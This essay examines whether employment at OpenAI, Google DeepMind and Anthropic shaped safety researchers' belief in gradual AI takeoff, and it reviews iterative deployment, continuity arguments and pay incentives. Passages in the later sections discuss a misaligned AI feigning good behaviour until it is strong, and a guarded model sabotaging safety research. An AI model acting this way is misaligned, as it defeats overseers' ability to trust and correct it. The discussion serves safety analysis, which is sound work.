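# Employment at AI companies and safety researchers' belief in gradual takeoff

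## What takeoff speed means, and how safety researchers came to work at AI companies

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it happens at the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which makes Claude). People at these companies have often held that very powerful AI will arrive gradually, over years, or at least that developers should try to make it arrive that way. OpenAI made this part of its stated strategy in 2023. Others in the field have expected a more sudden arrival. The question is whether working at these companies led safety researchers to believe that powerful AI will arrive gradually.

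There is reason to suspect a link between working at an AI company and believing in gradual takeoff. An AI company earns its money by releasing a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last. If AI develops gradually, those releases also serve as safety measures, because researchers and the public can find the faults of one system before a more dangerous one exists. If AI could go from useful to overwhelming in a few weeks, lessons from this year's product may be of little use, and the releases mostly bring the dangerous moment closer. A safety researcher who expects gradual development can therefore justify working on the product more easily than one who expects a sudden jump.

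Commercial interest does not always favor belief in gradual takeoff, though. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its October prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. People who expect a sudden takeoff also mainly have recursive self-improvement in mind. A company can therefore stand to gain from steady releases and rapid self-improvement at the same time, so anyone who explains staff beliefs by commercial interest has to specify which interest they mean and when it applied.

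### Takeoff, timelines and continuity

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A gradual takeoff, which many writers call "slow", lasts years and has large visible effects before the most dangerous systems exist. A fast takeoff lasts months or less and leaves little time to react. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of how soon human-level AI will arrive. A person can expect human-level AI in three years followed by a long takeoff, or in thirty years followed by a takeoff of a week.

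Progress is continuous if capability makes no large jumps while its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow smoothly. Continuous progress can still be very fast by the calendar, so it is not necessarily gradual, though the two are easily confused.

Suppose AI advances in ten equal steps from today's systems to something far beyond human ability, and roughly matches people after the fifth. The first step takes twelve months. Each new model then helps with the research and raises total research effort, human and machine together, by about 43%, so each step takes 30% less time than the one before. The first five steps take 33 months, and the last five, which are the takeoff, take less than six.

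| Assumption | Steps 1–5, up to human level | Steps 6–10, the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help; every step takes 12 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| Each step takes 30% less time than the one before | 33 months | 5.6 months |
| The same, but no step can take less than 3 months | 33 months | 15 months |

The last row allows for work that cleverer researchers cannot speed up, such as a long training run on a fixed number of chips. This restriction nearly triples the length of the takeoff. All three rows describe continuous progress, so two people who both expect continuity can still differ tenfold about takeoff speed, because they disagree about how much AI speeds up research and what it cannot speed up. A researcher who expects continuous progress therefore may not expect it to be gradual.

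A real discontinuity would be a jump from step five straight to step ten. One proposed cause is a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that a developer could suddenly apply to AI.

Takeoff speed matters for safety because it determines whether there is time to learn from weaker systems. In a takeoff lasting several years, researchers can study models that misbehave in small ways, correct the problems, and use each generation to help check the next. Governments, which tend to write rules after a harm has appeared, would also have time to respond. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, the methods that exist at the start would have to work on systems nobody has tested. A slow takeoff also has a drawback, since it gives more companies and states the chance to build dangerous systems of their own. Few people in the field dispute that a gradual takeoff would be safer than a fast one,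 but they disagree about which is coming and whether early releases make a gradual one more likely.

### How safety research moved into the companies

The AI safety field was very small in 2015. Stephen McAleese used a model to estimate that about 50 people were doing technical work that year in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), his second attempt to count the field's organisations and staff. A reader who was around at the time thought the number was at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The oldest groups on his list are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an academic centre founded in 2005. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI at the end of 2015, and both had small safety teams within a couple of years.

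Safety researchers were drawn to AI companies partly because the companies were building the systems that safety experiments required. According to a history of Anthropic by Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, Dario Amodei and coworkers at Google wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. The paper turned a largely philosophical worry into problems that researchers could study through experiments, such as a cleaning robot that games the measure of its own success.

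In 2017 the OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams jointly published a method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for training a system on people's choices between pairs of short clips of its behaviour. Their system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of what it did. The method later became a standard way of turning a raw language model into a chatbot that people will pay for, after which it was hard to separate safety research from product development.

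Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. All seven had left OpenAI the year before, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with AI, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

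These people were worried about AI before they took their jobs. That doesn't show whether they already believed in a gradual takeoff, since someone can be very worried and hold any view about how fast takeoff will be.

The companies have since grown far beyond their founding groups. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Palazzolo put Anthropic at around 3,000 in May 2026, and Nolan reported more than 5,000 that November. These totals include salespeople and engineers who do not work on safety. Even so, fewer than one in fifty of Anthropic's present employees can have been there at the start of 2023, so the founders' motives are little evidence of why most of their colleagues work there today.

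Safety researchers who join now give much the same practical reason as their predecessors. In *AGI Safety and Alignment @ Google DeepMind is hiring*, the team told applicants that access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power allows research that would be hard to do outside a frontier company. The team added that policymakers will typically give more weight to a step taken by Google than to the same step taken by a smaller company.

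Safety researchers' work inside AI companies has been changing too. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write on behalf of the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on existential risk from AI. The group used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, partly because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. Now it works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the product. Shah and Farquhar say this is because current models are probably similar enough to the future systems that will substantially accelerate AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other.

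The team's new way of working depends on this belief about continuity, which is not obviously a belief in gradual takeoff. The team's reasons for the change also include the possibility of short timelines in which near-future Gemini models drive AI research themselves.

Part of the community that staffed Anthropic has turned against it. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters, including a former Anthropic researcher, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In 2021, people worried about AI and people at Anthropic were overlapping circles of friends. They now look much more like two camps. This makes staff views easier to compare with outsiders' views but harder to interpret, because some of the sharpest outside critics are former staff.

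### How much of the field the companies employ

No one seems to have made a careful count for 2026, and the published figures measure different things.

The lowest estimate is McAleese's, from September 2025. He counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, of whom 85, or about 14%, are at three AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. For non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, he estimates about 500 people, with ten each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic, although Anthropic does have policy staff. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

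Readers thought the company figures looked small. One put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating, since he counted only teams that work full-time on safety and the companies were growing quickly. It has since become harder to decide which teams to count. Shah and Farquhar say that work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models, has spread from their team to a "huge number" of others at the company. The 14% is therefore best treated as a lower bound.

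Safety papers are easier to count than safety researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It found that 383 of them, about a third, had authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, and 795 came from six leading American universities. These are actual counts, but the sample leaves out nonprofits and all other universities, and the definition of safety is broad enough to include bias and reliability in ordinary products.

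Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities in the sample. Good research surely explains some of this, but another reason is probably that more people read a paper about a famous model by the people who built it than would read the same paper about a small academic model.

The highest estimate is a guess by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's argument takes place. In the comments under his essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, he wrote that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the frontier companies. He did not say how he weighted talent. He gave the figure while complaining that opinions about how hard it is to align AI (to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend) are "quite a lot downstream of the incentives frontier labs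 face". The difficulty of alignment is related to takeoff speed but is a separate question.

The guess is closer to the headcount than it looks. By McAleese's numbers, there are 519 technical researchers outside the three companies and 85 inside, so the companies would hold half of the talent if the average insider counted for about six outsiders. If he missed half of the insiders, each would need to count for only about three. Whether that weighting is fair depends on how one defines talent and how much of an insider's output one credits to the company's models and computing power. Influence may matter more than talent in how an employer might shape the opinions of a whole field, and the citation counts favour Habryka on influence.

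### Four ways to end up a gradualist on a company salary

If company staff turn out to be more gradualist than outsiders, four explanations would fit about equally well, and comparing average opinions on a single date cannot distinguish them. It can help to know when people formed their views, what they say after they leave the company, and what they do when the evidence changes.

Selection means that the difference comes from who joins and who stays. A researcher who expects a gradual takeoff has good reason to join a company whose safety plan relies on learning from each model in turn, while one who expects a sudden takeoff has little. If selection explains the whole difference, staff held their present views before they applied, those views changed little afterwards, and people who resign expect a faster takeoff, on average, than the colleagues who stay.

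Motivated reasoning affects people after they join a company. They judge arguments more favourably when the conclusion suits their interests, usually without noticing. If this explains researchers' views, their opinions should drift towards their employer's position in the years after they join, while the opinions of outsiders who read the same arguments should not. The effect should be strongest in those with the most to lose. The stakes at Anthropic are now large. Nolan puts its market value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day's trading, though it has fallen since. Opinions should also shift when people's interests change. For example, if a company's plans come to depend on recursive self-improvement, its staff should begin to find fast progress less alarming.

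Another possibility is that staff do not believe what they appear to believe. Employers can restrict what their researchers publish, and people hold back criticism of colleagues and bosses even when no rule requires it. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. Such limits on speech would leave too few dissenters in the public record, even if private opinion inside the companies stayed close to opinion outside. In that case, anonymous surveys should give different results from signed statements, and former employees should describe doubts they had while still in the job. This explanation does not apply to researchers who changed their minds only after resigning.

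The last possibility, which flatters the companies, is that their staff know more. Strauss and colleagues list information that only the companies can see, including logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. If this evidence led staff to believe in gradual takeoff, they should have changed their minds first, and outsiders should have followed as the evidence came out. Staff forecasts should have been more accurate than outsiders'. Staff should also change their views whenever the evidence changes, even if it supports a faster takeoff and that is awkward for their employer.

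The list may not contain the right kind of evidence. Usage logs and incident reports describe today's products, so they help in judging whether society can adapt to AI a step at a time. They are much less useful for predicting how quickly AI would improve once it could do most of the research itself. The useful insider evidence on that question is a measurement of how much AI already speeds up the company's own work, and outsiders have seen very little of it.

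## The companies' case for gradual development and early release

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. The essay defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and explained how OpenAI hoped to build them without disaster. The argument concerns what both developers and everyone else learn when a system is released.

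### Learning by releasing weaker systems

The argument starts from how badly people predict AI. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and gave two of its own mistakes as examples. It had not expected the scale of training to matter nearly as much as it did, and it had planned to publish everything it made but later decided that was wrong. If forecasts are this unreliable, a developer can't list in advance everything that will go wrong with a powerful system. But it can release a weaker one first, watch how people use and abuse it, fix what breaks and apply the lessons to the next. OpenAI hoped this would leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

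Society would also learn from gradual release. OpenAI expected powerful AI to speed up progress generally, and thought people would cope better if they could adjust gradually. They could see the benefits and harms, adapt the economy, pass regulations and work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". This seems to me the stronger part of the argument, because it doesn't require weak systems to work internally like more capable ones. Legislators who have dealt with today's chatbots know more about AI than those who haven't, whatever later systems are like. The argument does require enough time between releases for people to act.

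Altman said OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and would change its plans significantly if releases came to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. The company favoured independent audits before releases and thought the leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. Altman gave no number or test for any of these conditions, so an outsider can't tell from the statement when the company ought to stop.

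There was already some evidence that companies learn things from release that they do not learn from laboratory testing. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that real use had exposed weaknesses in the standard tests. It also reported that basic safety research made the models more useful commercially. These findings are good reasons to think that release helps a company understand misuse by people, but they are little help in judging how a far more capable system with aims of its own would behave.

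In a footnote, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination of AGI timing and takeoff speed was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". OpenAI's reason was that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because coordination seemed easier and there would be less of a compute overhang. If takeoff were slow either way, longer timelines would give just as much time during takeoff and more time before it.

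The footnote proposes giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it. Suppose one path has ten years of preparation and then a one-year takeoff, and another has six years of preparation and then a three-year takeoff. The second path is two years shorter overall but has two more years of takeoff. It is better only if a year of takeoff is worth more than two years of preparation. That could well be true, since during takeoff researchers can run experiments on the systems that matter. But while a company can shorten timelines by working faster, it is much less clear that it can lengthen a takeoff. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much takeoff time an early start would add.

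In its statement, OpenAI favored gradual change but forecast a takeoff with a slow start and a fast finish. Discussing AI that can accelerate its own progress, Altman wrote that he expected the last stages to go "pretty quickly", even after a slow start. A safety researcher could therefore have agreed with the whole statement while expecting the last part of takeoff to last only months.

Altman thanked OpenAI's team and ten outside readers of the draft. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, and Brad Smith and Kevin Scott were executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe worked on governance at DeepMind, and Brian Chesky was the chief executive of Airbnb. Holden Karnofsky came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, was the best-known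 advocate of the view that takeoff would be slow. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where many people expected a fast takeoff. The readers did not necessarily endorse the draft, and Soares published his comments to show how much he disagreed.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page from March 2025. The company used to picture AGI as a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argued that if AGI arrives in a single moment, developers can only practise for it by handling today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a series, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

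This was a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI had already in 2023 called the first AGI a point on a continuum. The 2025 page does leave out any expectation of a quick final stage, but OpenAI still thought AGI would start to transform the world within a few years.

OpenAI's example of the old way of thinking was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it had at first declined to release in full, a caution it now called "outsized". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. The company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said none of this rested on a belief that AGI would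 arrive suddenly.

The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which lists Brundage among its authors, cites the danger of fake news articles, online impersonation and spam as the reason for the decision. Someone could worry about these dangers without any view on how AGI will arrive. OpenAI published a small version in February and one about three times larger in May, when it began to call the process "staged release". In August it released a version half the size of the full model, while four research groups studied disinformation, use by extremists, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI said their findings could change its plan for the full model.

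The full model came out in November. By then OpenAI had learned that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the half-size version (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72) and that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In 2023 OpenAI recommended this same method of releasing something weak, learning from it, and then deciding about the next version.

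OpenAI's later account has some support, though. In February, the company decided to withhold the full model and discuss the matter again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described staged release as a revision of that stance. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and hoped it would serve as a case study for later release decisions, so it was partly rehearsing for more dangerous systems. But someone who expects a gradual takeoff has just as much reason to rehearse, so the episode is weak evidence of which picture of AGI the company had in mind.

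Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the page treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that releasing models was helpful on balance for the time being. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he pointed out that critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, which it could not have undone. Staged release let OpenAI test whether GPT-2 was harmless while it could still stop.

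If Brundage is right, OpenAI was cautious in 2019 even though it didn't expect AGI to arrive suddenly. In that case, a change in its forecast can't explain why it later became more willing to release its models.

### Continuous in inputs, fast by the calendar

OpenAI offered little evidence that progress would be continuous, but Google DeepMind's safety researchers offered some in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases the company's plan on five assumptions, including "approximate continuity". The paper uses continuity in the sense explained earlier, with data added to the inputs. The plan can tolerate surprises if no model goes from useless to reliable at a task in one step, surprises are rare enough for the company to handle with emergency fixes, and any sudden gain stays within a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses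 still limit the harm.

They support the assumption with four claims, starting with one about the history of technology. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving one thing, the work divides into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one problem improves the whole only a little, because the unsolved problems still limit it. Historical searches have found several jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but not many given how widely people looked.

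The evidence from AI itself comes mainly from tests that average over many tasks. Researchers have predicted the scores of models trained with ten times more computing power, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In a narrower experiment, they predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power.

Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Models have sometimes failed at a task until they reached a certain size and then suddenly succeeded, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90%. Their two examples are GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models. Each jump involved about ten times more computing power.

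Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per part the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%, so the score rises sharply while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Shah and colleagues admit that this is only partly reassuring, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in real life, as when a single fatal error stops a program from running.

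Finally, they argue that no specific proposal for how a jump might happen looks likely. They take threshold effects most seriously, for example a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare. I find the overall case fairly strong for models trained the way companies trained them up to 2025, but weaker for a period in which AI does the research, since there is no past record of one.

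Shah and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the speed of progress by the calendar, since AI systems that take over AI research could raise the total research effort, and capabilities with it, enormously in a short time. To judge whether such a runaway is plausible, they use a model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research effort grows in proportion to A.

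The outcome then depends on r = λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. With λ set to 1, for example, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 15% more if r is 0.83.

The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas the median estimate is above 1, but the data are too poor to rule out a value below 1. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes it overpredict a runaway, and growth in the number of chips, which makes it underpredict one. Shah and colleagues conclude that a runaway is plausible and that a safety plan has to allow for one.

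They allow for it by having AI do much of the safety research as well. They hope that a leap that surprises humans would not be a leap relative to the AI labour spent preparing for it. They expect AI to speed up capabilities and safety research about equally in the near future, because both involve writing code and running experiments, but they say the longer-term effect is hard to predict. The company's formal safety plan therefore relies on continuity but is compatible with a very fast takeoff, so a Google DeepMind researcher who defends it could expect either a gradual or a fast one.

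### Why study the strongest models

Anthropic's argument was more about access to frontier models, the most capable ones available, than about releasing them. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published within weeks of Altman's statement, said that a major reason the company exists is to do safety research on these models. It argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and corrects answers by a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, the paper said, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models.

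Anthropic also gave a more basic reason: large models differ in kind from small ones and can show "sudden, unpredictable changes". This is a good reason to study the largest models, but it also suggests that present models may be a poor guide to future ones. Sudden changes can still be compatible with some prediction. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws, which show that overall performance improves predictably as models grow, even though particular abilities may appear without warning.

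The company did not expect the transition to be slow. It guessed that the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years, and it thought that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It said it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected. It also said its staff might be "biased by our work on AI development" into overestimating the pace of progress, which would push them away from gradualism.

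Anthropic's argument for training powerful models does not by itself justify selling them. The company finished its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that staying far behind the leading companies would slow the research it thought vital.

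### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

Soares objected to the central step of Altman's argument while it was still a draft. He did not think that releasing a series of weak systems would help with the one-shot problems he expected or smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw. He also pointed out that developers can learn a lot by studying the inner workings of systems they already have, and that years of such work remained. He suspected, too, that the argument was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of building stronger models. Altman had written in the draft that OpenAI wanted to "avoid" having only one shot, and he changed this to "minimize" in the published statement. He left the sentence about preferring a gradual transition unchanged.

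The worry arises because an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its capabilities grow smoothly. An AI that wants something its makers don't want has nothing to gain from resisting them while it is too weak to succeed. During that time it may behave just like an AI that shares their aims, so years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it will do when it is stronger. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Google DeepMind's plan in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*. He expects abrupt shifts in behaviour as new strategies become viable for AI systems. Anthropic granted something close to this in 2023, when it warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

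In 2025 MIRI published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute. The author argues that OpenAI seemed to confuse "continuous" with slow and manageable, and that predicting the world will change beyond recognition in a few years doesn't make the change any safer. The author also notes that OpenAI said in 2023 that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because humans can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Yet OpenAI's 2025 page gave an example from 2022 of a method that improves as models do, in which AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws in AI-written text.

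I think this last point is only partly fair. AI-written criticism is an attempt to fix the weakness that OpenAI admitted, so its date doesn't count against it. But nobody had shown that it would work on a system far smarter than the people reading the criticism, and OpenAI wrote that using intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven".

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's models would be that similar to one another.

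OpenAI mostly conceded the point, replying that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. As the risks grow, it might test models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools a model has developed and keep the model private. These measures would limit the damage from a bad surprise but would not make one less likely.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a better reply. They agree that watching for harm and then fixing it is not enough when the harm could be catastrophic. In their view, lessons from a chatbot need to carry over only to the next generation of models, not all the way to a superintelligence. Those models then help make the generation after them safe. They call this bootstrapping, and continuous progress keeps each step small enough for it to work.

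Bootstrapping is difficult because every step has to succeed. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, and nobody could repair a failure later, all of the first ten would go well only about 60% of the time. Shah and colleagues also note that bootstrapping needs models that really are trying to help. A misaligned model under close guard might be unable to cause a disaster but still sabotage the safety research it was doing.

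Anthropic suggested looking for hidden bad aims directly. Researchers can deliberately train traits such as deception into small, harmless models and study how the traits change with size. They can also try to read a model's aims from its internal workings. If a model passes even very hard tests, Anthropic wrote, its makers may be in a very good situation or a very bad one, and telling the two apart without looking inside the model seems "nearly impossible". How well researchers can look inside a model depends on research results and has little to do with release dates.

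## The case that jobs and business interests shaped researchers' beliefs

Belief in a gradual takeoff is convenient for people who work at companies that sell AI models, because it makes releasing models part of safety work, whereas a sudden takeoff may be a reason to withhold them. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test" for the field. People who expected continuous progress saw the release as a chance to learn, while people who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety.

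ChatGPT was also the product that made OpenAI a large business. A researcher's forecast of takeoff therefore affected whether they saw the company's main source of income as a contribution to safety or a danger. Releases bring in revenue either way, and that revenue pays for the next model, the safety team and its computing power. Holding a model back costs money immediately, while the benefit would be preventing an accident that nobody could point to afterwards.

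Even a small bias could change which releases a researcher supports. Suppose a researcher thinks that releasing a model does one unit of good if progress is continuous and three units of harm if it isn't. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of continuous progress is above 75%. If the researcher would put that chance at 72% based on the arguments alone, but a salary and pleasant colleagues raise the estimate to 78%, they would support releases they would otherwise oppose. A six-point difference would be hard to notice in a forecast this uncertain, even for the person making it.

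Commercial interest strongly predicts that staff will find some justification for releasing models, but only weakly predicts that the justification will be gradualism. A company that wants to release a model can argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, or that a rival will release a similar one anyway, and neither argument depends on takeoff speed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years before joining Anthropic in late 2025, thinks the only viable case for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise do it. Staff who want to feel at ease about their work can accept that argument however fast they expect takeoff to be. A company that raises money on the promise of self-improving AI may even find forecasts of a fast takeoff useful.

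Some readers suspected a rationalisation as soon as OpenAI published its 2023 statement. One early commenter distrusted the thinking behind the footnote on short timelines and slow takeoff, and would not have been surprised if Altman had found the argument to fit a plan he already had. The commenter didn't dismiss the argument, having seen someone who ran no AI company make a similar case about coordination a few years before, but found OpenAI's conduct harder to accept. The footnote assumed that developers could coordinate better if AGI came soon, yet in the commenter's view ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination harder. Such a mismatch between a company's behaviour and its own argument is better evidence of rationalisation than the company's financial interest alone. Soares had the same suspicion, but he blamed the pleasure of building stronger models, which researchers can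 feel without owning shares.

Brundage was similarly suspicious of the 2025 page. He wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking what the company hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way", Nolan reported. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, told Nolan that the page felt like "marketing". He may be right, but the page is weak evidence about researchers' beliefs, because a company can slant a web page without changing the mind of anyone on its safety team.

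### Pay and shares

Staff at these companies usually receive shares as well as a salary. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, one reader said the company offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, and Carlsmith noted that shares are a large part of total pay. His job was to help write the document on how Claude should behave, and another reader asked why anyone in such a role would accept shares, since a finding that further training was unsafe could cost them a fortune.

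Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but took the shares anyway. He wanted money to give away, and also for security, time and perhaps raising children. He planned to arrange his finances so that neither leaving Anthropic nor a collapse in its shares would cause him hardship, and to reconsider if his role or influence changed. He also thought that if safety staff in particular were asked to refuse shares, and earned much less than the people who make models stronger as a result, researchers who care about both safety and money would move to the better-paid work. The company could pay safety staff the same amount in cash, but they would also have a large salary to lose.

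Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that the value of their shares had played almost no part in their thinking, even when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They worried more about the influence of their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. When a reader replied that people don't notice everything that sways them, the employee agreed and accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them. The employee had also made a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, which reduces their private gain, though the size of the gift still depends on the share price.

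It is less clear how owning shares would influence researchers' views on takeoff in particular. One researcher's forecast doesn't move a share price, so nobody gets richer by becoming a gradualist. A co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to accelerate AI, made a similar point after a critic accused him and his partners of motivated reasoning. He argued that billionaires sometimes vote for higher taxes because a single vote won't change their tax bill, and that friends influence people's opinions more than money does.

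Nobody is rewarded for the belief itself, but a belief can still make a lucrative job comfortable. Suppose a researcher with $2 million in shares comes to think that each release brings a sudden takeoff closer. The researcher can resign and lose any unvested shares, or stay and feel bad about it. A researcher who comes to think that takeoff will be gradual can keep the job and the shares without feeling bad.

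Critics of the companies also have incomes that could shape their beliefs. In the argument about Mechanize, one commenter pointed out that MIRI paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known founder, $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the donations funding those salaries would probably stop if they said the danger was small. Others thought the comparison unfair. Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could earn more by going back. A researcher on OpenAI's team for severe risks could expect a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000 and perhaps another $500,000 in shares.

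Yudkowsky answered that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for a rush to build advanced AI, that making such AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical safety work would not finish in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. The 2001 change took some courage, since it undercut the funder's reason for giving. But the commenter had asked whether MIRI could afford to become less alarmed, and both changes made it more alarmed.

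Reputation may affect beliefs about takeoff more than salary does, on both sides of the debate. A writer who has predicted a sudden takeoff for twenty years would lose standing by concluding that it will be gradual. An Anthropic researcher who came to expect a sudden takeoff would lose some standing too, but probably less, because Anthropic never promised a slow transition in its official documents.

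### Colleagues

Carlsmith worried that his future colleagues, as well as his shares, could influence his views. He wrote that a company can be an echo chamber and that people absorb the opinions around them. He had published many of his main views on AI before joining, and he meant to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. He would not promise to keep his views, because he might learn something at the company that justified a change. That is reasonable, but if he later moved toward his colleagues' opinions, it would be hard to tell whether he had learned something or absorbed their views.

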